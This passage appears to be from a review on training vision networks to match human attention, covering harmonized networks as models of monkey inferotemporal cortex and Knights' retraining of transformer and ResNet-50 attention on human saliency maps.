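Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) later tested harmonized networks as models of the brain in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, using recordings from two monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system. Among 135 ordinary networks, those with higher accuracy on ImageNet tended to predict the neurons' responses less well. Six harmonized networks predicted the responses better than any of the ordinary ones.

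The harmonization used no neural recordings, so this tests whether the training had wider effects. The evidence is narrow, though, because each monkey saw only 14 pictures and the electrodes were in areas known for responding to faces. ClickMe players nearly always painted the faces of animals, so the harmonized networks may have done well mainly because they had learned to rely on faces. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) also claims that more accurate networks need not be more brain-like.

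In *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, Knights (2026) retrained only the attention layers of a vision transformer to match SALICON maps. A control network received the same maps paired with the wrong pictures. The correctly trained network agreed with people better than both the control and the original network on all five measures, while its accuracy stayed practically the same.

Some of the changes were very small. On the scale Knights used, people gave living things 0.077 more attention than inanimate objects. The difference was 0.021 in the original network, 0.025 in the control trained on mismatched maps, and 0.029 after training on the correct maps. Training on the correct maps therefore closed about a seventh of the gap between the original network and people, twice as much as training on mismatched maps.

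Knights presents the unchanged accuracy as a benefit, because the network became easier to interpret without becoming less accurate. The unchanged accuracy could also mean that the attention maps had little influence on the decisions, as in many of Jain and Wallace's tests on text. Covering the regions that gained attention, and comparing the effect on the network's decisions before and after the training, would help distinguish the two explanations.

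The same procedure failed on a convolutional network. Knights trained the Grad-CAM maps of a ResNet-50 to match the human maps, but the correlation between the two fell from 0.39 to 0.11, and the network's accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7%. He suggests that transformers are better suited to such training because their attention layers are separate from the layers that store knowledge about objects. But harmonization had raised both agreement and accuracy in a ResNet-50, so the failure may come from the procedure rather than from convolutional networks in general. Fel and colleagues trained the whole network on ImageNet with gradient maps and ClickMe data, while Knights adjusted an already trained network using the coarse maps of one late layer.
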